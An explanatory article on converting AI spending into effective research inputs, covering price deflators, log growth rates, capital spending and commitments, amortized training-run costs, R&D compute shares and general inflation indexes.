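# Deflating AI spending: converting dollars into effective research inputs

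## What it means to deflate AI spending, and why forecasters do it

Deflating a spending series means dividing it by a price index to convert money into a quantity of goods. Economists do this with wages, output and government budgets because a dollar buys different amounts in different years. Forecasters of AI progress do it because dollars are often the best input figures they have. Companies disclose spending in their financial accounts, but AI labs rarely publish how many calculations their research used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found almost no public data on what the labs spend running AI systems as research workers.

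The right deflator for AI spending depends on what a forecaster wants to know. Forecasters can use an economy-wide price index to estimate what else the money could have bought, or the price of computing power to estimate how much computing it bought. To estimate research effort, they need an index that combines the price of computing power, which falls quickly, with researchers' pay, which does not. The three results can differ several-fold for the same budget.

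### Prices, quantities and quality

A laboratory that rents chips might spend $100 million in year one at $4 per chip-hour (one chip for one hour) and get 25 million chip-hours. If it spends $200 million in year two, when the price is $2, it gets 100 million chip-hours, which is four times as many for twice the money.

The laboratory's spending of $100 million in year one and $200 million in year two is nominal, meaning it is measured in dollars of the year in which the laboratory spent them. A price index tracks the price of a good, or of a basket of goods, relative to a base year. With year one set to 1, the index for chip-hours is 0.5 in year two. Dividing $200 million by 0.5 gives $400 million at year-one prices, four times the original budget, which matches the fourfold increase in chip-hours. An index used this way is called a deflator. The word suggests shrinkage because most prices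 rise, but when the price falls, the division makes the later figure larger.

If prices across the economy rose 3% between the two years, the $200 million is worth about $194 million in year-one dollars ($200 million divided by 1.03). This is real spending, which uses a general price index to restate spending in the dollars of one fixed year. Real spending rose 94%, while chip-hours rose 300%.

The chips may also have improved. If the laboratory rents newer chips in year two that do twice as many calculations per hour, it gets eight times the calculations, and the price per calculation falls to a quarter of what it was. Quality adjustment includes such improvements in the price index. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does this for the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the price of a basket of household goods. When a somewhat different product replaces one that has left the shops,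 the statisticians estimate the value of the change in quality and remove it from the price comparison.

With AI chips the adjustment reverses the sign of the price change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared Nvidia's GB300 with the same company's P100 of 2016. In 2025 dollars the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. A price index for "one top Nvidia chip" would show steep inflation over the period. An index for a unit of computing speed would show a collapse in price. (The performance figures are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real workloads can fall well short of them.)

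### The spending identity

Spending is price times quantity. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and comparing two dates gives the rule on which every conversion from dollars to inputs relies:

**growth in spending = growth in prices + growth in quantities**

All three terms are log growth rates, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later value to the earlier one. In the example, spending grew by ln 2 = 0.69 and the price of a chip-hour changed by ln 0.5 = −0.69, so hours grew by ln 2 − ln 0.5 = ln 4 = 1.39, a fourfold increase.

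Subtracting the percentage change in price from the percentage change in spending approximates real growth well when both changes are small, as when spending grows 5% and prices rise 3%. The error is much larger when quantities double or triple within a year, as AI series often do. If spending rises 100% and the price falls 50%, subtraction gives an increase of 150%, but the true increase is 300%.

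Cunningham and colleagues apply the identity to a laboratory's whole research budget. Growth in research effort equals growth in total research spending minus growth in input prices, weighting each input's price growth by its share of spending.

People who write about AI express growth in several units, sometimes within one paragraph. "3x a year" means that the quantity triples each year, an increase of 200%. (An increase of 300% would be 4x.) The log growth rate is ln 3, or about 1.10, which economists sometimes write as 110% a year in continuous terms. The percentage increase is the growth factor minus one, times 100. The log rate is the natural logarithm of the factor, and e raised to the log rate gives the factor again. The doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the log rate.

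| Yearly change | Percentage | Log growth rate | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | +400% | 1.61 | doubles in 5.2 months |
| 3x | +200% | 1.10 | doubles in 7.6 months |
| 2x | +100% | 0.69 | doubles in 12 months |
| 1.49x | +49% | 0.40 | doubles in 1.7 years |
| falls to one third | −67% | −1.10 | halves in 7.6 months |

The 3x line and the last line have log rates of equal size and opposite sign, although the percentages (200 and 67) look unrelated. This helps when comparing sources, since one author writes that efficiency triples and another that the computing needed falls by two thirds. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, converts three published estimates to halving times. A halving about every 8 months, a guess of about 4x a year and an estimate of about 3x a year become 8, 6 and 7½ months, which are much closer than the original figures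 look.

The annual rate for a series that covers several years is the logarithm of the total change divided by the number of years. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The natural logarithm of 700 is 6.55, and dividing by seven years gives 0.94, which is a fall of about 2.5x per year.

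### Computing power and the other inputs to research

Researchers count computing work in FLOP, short for floating point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures speed. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second for an hour does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Physical compute is the number of calculations done, whatever the quality of the software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the physical compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year.

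Better software gets more capability from the same amount of compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so if this year's methods reach last year's performance with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The term is a little narrow, since cleaner and better-chosen training data also reduce the compute needed. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also defines it. If physical compute grows 5x in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x, and the log growth rates add (1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71).

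*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the research work that AI systems supply when they run on a given stock of machines. This is a quantity of labour, so its growth rate is not comparable with that of effective training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues define research effort as a single index that combines three inputs to AI research: people, experimental compute and AI labour. Experimental compute is the computing used for research runs, as opposed to the final training run of a released model. AI labour is the work of AI systems that write code or carry out other research tasks. Laboratories pay for it through inference compute, the computing that a finished model uses when it runs. Until recently, forecasters could leave out AI labour without much harm. In July 2026, however, OpenAI reported that the share of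 its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

The price index used to deflate research spending leaves out algorithmic efficiency, because that is what the research produces. If a forecaster deflates a research budget with the price of *effective* compute, the input already includes the discoveries, and any later comparison of discoveries with inputs will partly compare the discoveries with themselves.

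### Three questions and their deflators

Suppose the laboratory in the example also spends $100 million on researchers in year one and $200 million in year two, while pay per researcher rises 10%. Each category of its spending has then doubled in dollars.

| Question | Deflator | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| What could the money have bought elsewhere? | General price index (up 3%) | 1.9x |
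| How much machine time did the chip budget buy? | Price of compute (down 50% per chip-hour, 75% per calculation) | 4x in chip-hours, 8x in calculations |
| How much research effort did the whole budget buy? | Index of research input prices, combining pay (up 10%) and compute | Between 1.8x (people) and 8x (calculations) |

Deflating AI spending by a general price index measures its opportunity cost, or what the money could have bought elsewhere. This is the right measure for judging how large AI spending is relative to the rest of the economy, and so whether investors can keep raising it. The usual deflators are the CPI and the GDP price index, which covers everything a country produces. According to the notes to *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), the staff of the statistics site Our World in Data considered nominal figures of little use for comparing AI investment across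 years. They would have preferred an index of the goods that AI investors actually buy, but none existed, and after some debate they settled on the US CPI. They state that the result measures opportunity cost, not the volume of AI goods.

National statisticians have long deflated research spending in general. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2002*, a handbook for research statistics, recommends the GDP deflator by default, as an approximate measure of the opportunity cost of doing the research. The page for the *Annexes to the Frascati Manual* still refers statisticians to that guidance in the absence of anything newer.

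To estimate how much machine time AI spending bought, forecasters divide it by the price of computing power, measured as the cost of either buying a chip of a given speed or renting one for an hour. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by an average dollar of chip spending rose about 45% a year between 2023 and 2025 in nominal dollars, and about 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars. The difference is consumer price inflation of roughly 3% a year. The 45% figure goes with nominal spending and the 49% figure with inflation-adjusted spending; swapping them either counts inflation twice or ignores it.

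Machine time is the natural measure of spending on a training run, because most of that money buys compute. Converting a whole laboratory budget into machine time badly overstates the input, because it treats salaries as if they were spent on compute.

Most forecasts of AI progress depend on how much research effort the spending bought, which is the hardest deflation question to answer. According to the OECD manual, a special research deflator is justified when research costs move very differently from costs in general. The manual describes building one by taking each type of cost's share of spending from surveys, finding a price series for each, and combining them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has such an index. NIH's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Price Index* page lists the general index alongside the Biomedical Research and Development Price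 Index, which indicates how much the NIH budget must change to keep its purchasing power.

Neither index carries over to AI. According to the OECD manual, research costs would rise somewhat faster than general prices over the long run. In its 1999 figures for industry, labour made up 44% of research costs, while instruments and equipment made up 9%. AI laboratories spend heavily on computing, and its price falls while pay does not. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that no existing deflator fits AI research, and they ask the laboratories to publish their own deflators alongside their spending.

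Experts have not settled on one price index even for ordinary research. *Constructing a Price Deflator for R&D*, written for national accountants, lists several candidates, including an education deflator, the GDP deflator, and an index of input costs with or without a productivity adjustment.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that when a field already absorbs a great deal of money, doubling its spending need not double its real research input, because the extra demand pushes prices up. Dividing the budget by researchers' wages, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues did in their work on research productivity, removes part of the problem. But the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one, and a wage index will miss that. Erdil and colleagues also warn about omitted inputs. For example, explaining software progress by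 headcount alone credits researchers with gains that came from more computing power for experiments.

### Why forecasters need the input series

Forecasters of AI progress use input growth twice. When they look back, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort to get the return to research, a ratio that Erdil and colleagues consider adequate for rough estimates. Cunningham and colleagues put both growth rates at 3x a year, so their ratio is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. If they had estimated that research effort only doubled each year, the same efficiency gains would give ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, and research would look more productive even though nothing in the labs had changed. When forecasters look ahead, they project input growth and use it to predict progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*,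 do this for time horizon, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In their main model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons; if research labour does not slow down along with compute, the cut is about 45%. An error in the deflator affects both steps, and if the error changes over time, it can make steady progress look like an acceleration or hide a real one.

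## Choosing which dollars to count

A forecaster has to choose a spending series before dividing by a price index. At least six kinds are in use, and they differ in what they include and which years the money pays for.

| Series | What it includes | Period the dollars cover |
|---|---|---|
| Announced commitments | Purchase contracts, future leases, energy deals | Many years, often unstated |
| Capital spending | Chips, servers, networking, buildings, land, some leases | Year of purchase, for assets that last from six to 40 years |
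| Chip purchases | AI chips, sometimes whole servers | Year of purchase, for several years of use |
| Amortized cost of a training run | Value the hardware loses during the run, usually plus energy | The weeks or months of the run |
| Cloud bill | Rent for machines, including power, buildings and the provider's margin | Year of use |
| Laboratory's research budget | Staff, experiments, training runs, AI labour, data | Year of use |

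The best figure for estimating the return to research is the research budget minus final training runs, because it counts the inputs that produce better algorithms in the year researchers used them. Laboratories rarely publish it. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of laboratory research spending between people, data, experimental compute and inference among the biggest unknowns. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how they allocate compute and what share of research spending goes to capital, and that governments set up confidential reporting of both. For now, forecasters mostly start from one of the other spending series and correct it.

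### Commitments and capital spending

The largest figures in the news are commitments. In July 2026, Bloomberg counted about $2.4 trillion of purchase commitments, contractual obligations and leases at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. An August count came to about $3 trillion. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) notes that it is unclear over what period the companies will spend the money. Leases that have not started make up a good part of such totals. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put them at $1.09 trillion for the same four companies and Oracle, mostly for data centres.

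Some of this money will buy no computing for years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' accounts, reports that Meta has agreed to invest a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them only in 2028 and 2029. Commitments also grow at rates that have little to do with the machines in use. Alphabet's commitments were about $900 billion in July, roughly nine times the figure a year earlier, while its capital spending in the third quarter was 2.1 times that of a year earlier. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments had reached $1.08 trillion by the end of September, with some running past 2031. That total is more than five years of capital spending at the company's 2026 rate.

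Capital spending tracks purchases of machines more closely, since it records what companies spent on long-lived assets in a given period. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year.

Accounting rules affect these totals. Companies count finance leases, which resemble buying an asset on credit, as capital spending, but leave out operating leases, which resemble ordinary renting. In July 2026 Microsoft told investors that it would write off its data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15, which means more of its future data-centre leases will count as operating leases and drop out of capital spending. Microsoft changed its forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion for this reason alone, and its investment plans stayed the same.

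Capital spending also mixes assets with different useful lives. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Roughly two thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the June quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly general-purpose processors and the graphics chips (GPUs) that run AI models.

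If $50 billion of capital spending is split in Alphabet's proportions and each part is spread evenly over its life, the $32.5 billion of servers comes to $5.4 billion a year. The $17.5 billion of data centres comes to between $0.4 billion and $2.5 billion a year, depending on which life applies. The $50 billion therefore supplies roughly $6–8 billion of capacity in each of the first several years, and a forecaster who counts the whole sum as this year's input overstates that input six- to eightfold.

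For the same reason, a yearly research flow should not include the full price of land, buildings, power and long leases. A building finished in 2026 may house four or more generations of chips. Land does not wear out, so its yearly cost is the rent or the interest on the purchase price. Electricity belongs in the year the machines use it, while a grid connection or a ten-year energy contract mostly serves later years. A year of research should include one year's share of each of these costs. A cloud bill already includes that share because the provider sets its price to recover them.

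Even after this correction, most of the capacity is used outside the frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used 10–15%. Google devotes about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

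### Chips as a stock, compute as a flow

Chip purchases leave out the buildings, but a chip bought this year still supplies compute for several years. Each year's research therefore draws on the whole stock of machines, including those bought in earlier years.

Suppose a laboratory buys 10,000 identical chips every year and each chip works for five years. Its stock rises from 10,000 chips in the first year to 50,000 in the fifth, even though its purchases are flat. If it buys only 5,000 in the sixth year, while the first 10,000 retire, it still has 45,000, so a 50% fall in purchases reduces its available compute by 10%.

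When purchases grow at a steady rate for a long time, the stock grows at the same rate, so either series measures growth equally well. The two diverge when the growth of purchases changes, which is when forecasters look for an acceleration. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and the compute installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. Capital spending at the largest cloud companies grew about 70%. A forecaster could report growth of 3x, 2.7x or 1.7x for the same industry in the same year. The 3x figure differs from the 2.7x figure because it measures the stock rather than additions to it, and the 1.7x figure is lower than the 2.7x figure mostly because the price of compute fell.

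Data on chip purchases can also be too narrow. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that, on average, AI chips made up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of large training runs. The rest of the server made up 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%.

### Amortizing a training run

Amortization converts the purchase price of machines into a yearly or per-project cost by charging each project for the value the machines lose while it uses them. Cottier and colleagues calculated amortized costs for models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release.

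One method starts by estimating the acquisition cost per chip. When only the price of a bare GPU is available, it multiplies that price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover networking between servers, so a $10,000 chip counts as about $20,000.

Next they reduce this cost for the time that the chip has been available before training starts:

**start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)**

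The 0.14 is in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so a chip keeps 10^(−0.14), or 72%, of its value after a year and loses half in a little over two years. Cottier and colleagues took the rate from historical improvements in GPU price-performance. If new chips offer 38% more speed per dollar each year, a year-old chip has to be worth about 28% less than when it was new to compete with them.

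The last step charges the run for the value lost while it was going on:

**amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10**

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and the annual rate of loss is 0.14 × ln 10 = 0.32. The formula uses chip-hours because outsiders can estimate them more often than they can estimate the number of chips and the length of the run separately. It is a linear approximation, and its error is small for short runs. For a year-long run it gives a loss of 32%, while the exact loss is 28%.

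Cottier and colleagues estimate that the training hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million to acquire. Their amortized figure, including energy, is $40 million. That smaller figure can be roughly reconstructed from the value the hardware lost during training. This assumes that OpenAI used Nvidia's A100 chip, released in May 2020, and that training took 90 days and ended in August 2022. Allowing 90 days for the first chips to reach buyers, as the paper does, the hardware had been available for about 1.75 years when training began. By then it had kept 10^(−0.14 × 1.75), or 57%, of its value, which is $455 million. At 32% a year, it lost about $147 million a year, or $400,000 a day, which comes to $36 million over 90 days. Energy, at its average share of 9%, brings the total to roughly $40 million.

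OpenAI's training run used up about 5% of what the machines had cost. The rest of their value went to earlier and later work or disappeared as newer chips came out. The $800 million is the capital a company needed to attempt such a run, and Cottier and colleagues recommend it for judging barriers to entry. A measure of yearly research input should include only the $40 million.

Accountants depreciate servers differently from the formula above. A company that writes off a $1 billion cluster evenly over six years charges $167 million in the first year, while the formula gives about $276 million. After six years the cluster's accounting value is zero, but the formula leaves 14%. Cottier and colleagues tested other depreciation rates. A rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowered their cost estimates by 15% on average, a rate of 0.18 raised them by 10%, and a rate of 0.3 raised them by only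 30%. The effect is small because faster depreciation leaves the chips worth less at the start of training but makes them lose a larger fraction of that value during it. None of these changes made a significant difference to the growth rate.

Other errors are larger. Cottier and colleagues consider their amortized costs for models trained on GPUs accurate to within a factor of three or four, mainly because chip-hours and chip prices are uncertain. Their checks against known costs gave mixed results. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, an openly released language model, implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with an amortized estimate of $0.7 million and a cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million. For BLOOM-176B, built by an open research collaboration, grant and energy records imply a cost of about $1.2 million, which is closer to the amortized estimate of $0.9 million than to the cloud estimate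 of $2 million. The amortized method also omits data-centre buildings and interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware, which a cloud provider must recover from its customers.

A chip's market value falls as better chips appear, but the chip still does as many calculations per hour as it did when new. Every later conversion of amortized dollars therefore needs a price for using a chip of that age, such as its rental price. Dividing amortized dollars by the purchase price of new chips gives the wrong quantity.

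### How fast training costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues fitted exponential trends to four versions of the cost of a final training run.

| Measure of cost | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4x | 2.0x–2.9x | 41 |
| Same, without models trained on Google's own chips | 3.0x | 2.4x–3.7x | 22 |
| Chip-hours at cloud rental prices | 2.5x | 2.1x–3.1x | 36 |
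| Purchase cost of the hardware | 2.5x | 2.1x–3.0x | 40 |

The cloud method gave costs about twice as high on average but nearly the same growth rate, so it can be used for trends even where it is wrong about individual models. Costs are harder to estimate for models trained on Google's own chips, called TPUs, because Google was not selling them at the time of the study. Cottier and colleagues had to guess the chips' cost from manufacturing estimates and from the prices of comparable GPUs. For the TPU v4, those two approaches gave $2,203 and $12,119 per chip, and the paper used about $5,200. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raises estimated growth from 2.4x to about 3x a year. Over five years, costs would multiply by about 80 at the lower rate and 243 at the higher one.

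Extending the 2.4x trend from GPT-4's $40 million gives a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. OpenAI's next large model, GPT-4.5, kept roughly to the trend. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2025) assumed that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges give about $390 million. Two years of growth at 2.4x a year from $40 million gives $230 million amortized, or about $460 million after doubling for cloud prices. The agreement is weak support for the trend, since the low ends of the ranges give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

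OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains. This broke a trend in the cost of final training runs for at least one model generation. The trend had held for most of a decade, and OpenAI had set much of it.

### Final training runs and experiments

Developing a model takes more compute than its final training run. Researchers also try ideas at small scale, do larger test runs, generate training data, and train models that the company never releases. To account for this, Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development compute was between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this on evidence about GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's computing infrastructure.

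They then added research staff for four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They counted the people credited on each model, guessed what fraction of their time each person spent on it, and applied a median compensation of $330,000 a year. Staff made up 29–49% of development cost, or 19–33% if equity is excluded from their pay. Computing hardware made up 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284 and hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million, but the staff share hardly changed. The highest staff share, for Gemini Ultra, is based on a credits list of 941 people, many of whom may have contributed very little.

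Later evidence points to much more experimental compute. Josh You started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Assuming that "multiple" meant two, he estimated that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Adding the training compute gives $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute. The final runs of the models OpenAI released over roughly the following year cost about $500 million.

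Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They converted each released model's training compute into dollars by dividing it by the chip's realistic speed to get hours, then multiplying by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3. To allow for the delay between training and release, they matched each spending period with models released one quarter later.

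| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

All three multiples lie above the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed. The comparison is imperfect because they estimated the compute behind one model, while a company's R&D spending also covers research that feeds no particular release. The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without it the company's final-run share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's figure omits R&D on hardware it owns. Still, the companies differ more than thirtyfold in spending, and each spent at least three quarters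 of its R&D compute money on something other than final runs.

These are shares of dollars, and calculations may be split differently. Experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs and after failed jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer calculations than a dollar spent on final training.

These findings also make it hard to apply the staff shares of individual models to a whole laboratory. A project with $40 million of staff cost and $60 million of compute at a multiplier of 2.2 spends 40% on staff. At a multiplier of 10.4, its compute would cost $284 million and the staff share would fall to 12%. The true fall would be smaller, since the extra experiments also need people. How much compute a staff share is measured against matters a great deal when the shares serve as weights in a combined index.

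### When training cost stands in for research spending

Published estimates of training cost go back a decade and cover dozens of models, but they count only final training runs. Using them as the research input would understate OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending about tenfold. This error would cancel out of growth rates if final runs were a constant share of R&D compute spending, but that share changes over time.

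The clearest case is GPT-5, whose final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that spending on final runs fell from $500 million to $400 million over the same period. The log growth rate is then ln 0.8 = −0.22 for final-run spending and ln 1.8 = 0.59 for R&D compute spending.

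With efficiency tripling each year (a log rate of 1.10), the training series gives a return to research of −4.9, which would mean that laboratories speed up progress by doing less research. The R&D series gives 1.9, which at least has the right sign, though adjusting for prices and staff will change the figure.

Training cost is still the right series for questions about a single model, such as how expensive it is to match a given system or how much of its improvement came from a larger run. If nothing better exists, it can also indicate the long-run growth of research spending, as long as the forecaster averages over many models and allows for the ratio of training cost to research spending to drift.

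### A checklist for any spending series

- Is the same machine in the total twice? One cluster can appear as revenue at Nvidia, as capital spending at a cloud company and as a cloud bill at a laboratory. If a provider buys a $1 billion cluster and a laboratory rents it for $350 million a year, adding the two gives $1.35 billion for $350 million of yearly use. Laboratories now rent from one another too. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, so xAI's hardware purchases and Anthropic's bill overlap. For one laboratory, the bill for what it used is the safer figure. Google DeepMind mostly runs on machines its parent owns, and for it a forecaster has to estimate a share of the parent's stock and amortize that.

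- Do the dollars fall in the year of the research? Chip makers may book a sale before the buyer takes delivery, and installation takes more time. Epoch AI put cumulative chip sales at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but only 16 million were in operation if the lag was one quarter and 12 million if it was two. Deliveries also slip. Microsoft's capital spending in the September quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion, against a forecast of more than $50 billion, as Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reported. Accounting can shift research costs between years as well. Had OpenAI been spreading its research compute over three years instead of two, the same disclosure would imply $3 billion for 2024 instead of $2 billion.

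- How much of the compute served customers? OpenAI's 2024 figures, with research compute counted in full, add up to $6.8 billion, of which $5 billion, or 74%, was R&D. In 2025 its cloud bill was about $16 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that R&D and inference each took about half of its compute. The whole bill grew 2.4x, while R&D spending grew about 1.6x, from $5 billion to $8 billion. Inference for a laboratory's own research is AI labour and should stay in the research budget, although a company's accounts may file it with the inference it sells. OpenAI's bill also leaves out the computing that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud, which might add 25% to the company's total compute and nothing to its research.

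## Removing general inflation

A budget that includes the right spending in the right years is still in nominal dollars. AI spending grows so fast that removing general inflation changes little. The usual mistakes are treating real spending as a quantity of research and adjusting one series in a calculation but not another.

### What the general indexes measure

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the consumer price index (CPI) from prices at about 22,000 shops and service businesses and 6,000 homes, and weights each price change by the item's share of household spending (BLS, *Consumer Price Index*, 2026). The US central bank prefers the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which also covers spending on households' behalf, such as medical care that employers pay for.

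The GDP price index, or GDP deflator, includes machinery, buildings, government services and exports as well as consumer goods. It leaves out imports, so it does not rise when a cloud company pays more for imported servers. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) also publishes an index for gross domestic purchases, which covers everything that American households, companies and governments buy, wherever it was made. The producer price index (PPI) tracks the prices that domestic producers receive.

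All of these rose faster in 2026 than in 2025. According to BLS, the CPI was 4.2% higher in May than a year earlier, compared with a 2.7% annual increase in November 2025. The PCE index rose 3.8% in the year to October (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The PPI rose 6.5% over the same period, its biggest increase since November 2022 (Rugaber 2026, *Wholesale inflation declined last month yet remains stubbornly elevated*).

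Quarterly inflation rates vary more than yearly ones. Gross domestic purchases prices rose at an annual rate of 5.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026) and 2.7% in the third (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). An annual rate is how much prices would rise in a year if the quarter's pace continued. Prices rose only about 1.4% during the second quarter, so a forecaster who subtracts 5.8% from that quarter's unannualized spending growth removes about four times the actual price increase.

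Growth in the GDP deflator can be calculated from the published growth rates of nominal and real GDP. In the third quarter, nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% and real GDP at 4.3%, so the deflator rose at an annual rate of 1.8% (1.062 ÷ 1.043 − 1).

### What they show about an AI budget

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $8 billion in 2025. Consumer prices rose 2.7%, so the 2025 spending is worth $7.8 billion in 2024 dollars and could have bought 56% more household goods and services than the 2024 spending. The GDP deflator would make the same comparison for output of every kind, and the PPI for goods and services at producers' prices. None of these indexes measures how many chip-hours or researchers the money bought.

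The baskets have little to do with AI research. Energy accounted for over 60% of the CPI's rise in May 2026, and gasoline cost 37.4% more in October than a year earlier. "Computers, peripherals, and smart home assistants" have a weight of only 0.301% in the CPI, according to Counterpoint Research's *US inflation numbers show impact of memory shortage on PC prices*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reported that pace for the three months to October. Even a full year of it would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the index.

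The choice of general price index matters little for AI spending. Capital spending at the four largest cloud companies grew 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. After deflation, growth is 77% with the PCE index (1.84 ÷ 1.038) and 73% with the PPI (1.84 ÷ 1.065). Over a decade, 3% annual inflation raises prices by 34%, while spending that grows 2.4x a year rises about 6,300-fold.

The GDP deflator is a sensible default for measuring opportunity cost. The CPI is better when the other series in the calculation already use it, as Epoch AI's chip data and Our World in Data's do. The PPI is a poor choice because it includes some of the AI industry's own costs. Electronic component prices rose 4.2% in October 2026 alone, partly because of demand from data centres. The other indexes also include some of this AI-driven inflation. A Minneapolis Federal Reserve study found that AI hardware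 demand was adding about 0.4 percentage points to US inflation, according to The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026).

The CPI also has a gap in October 2025, when a government shutdown kept BLS from collecting survey data. As a result, BLS could not publish an overall 12-month change for October 2026. Epoch AI set its price level for the fourth quarter of 2025 by averaging November and December.

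### Share of GDP

Dividing AI spending by GDP in the same year avoids the need for a price index. Both figures are in that year's dollars, so general inflation cancels out. In log growth rates:

**growth in share of GDP = growth in spending − growth in nominal GDP**

American companies invested in computers at an annual rate of $186 billion at the end of 2024 and $326 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Private fixed investment*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. US GDP was about $30 trillion and then $31 trillion, so this investment rose from 0.6% to 1.0% of GDP.

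Forecasters want this measure to judge how long spending can keep growing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of about $730 billion in 2026, a little over 2% of US GDP. If that total kept growing 84% a year and nominal GDP grew 6%, the share would multiply by 1.74 each year and reach about 20% in 2030. That is roughly the share of GDP that American companies and households now invest in everything, including housing. Spending growth would have to slow well before then unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

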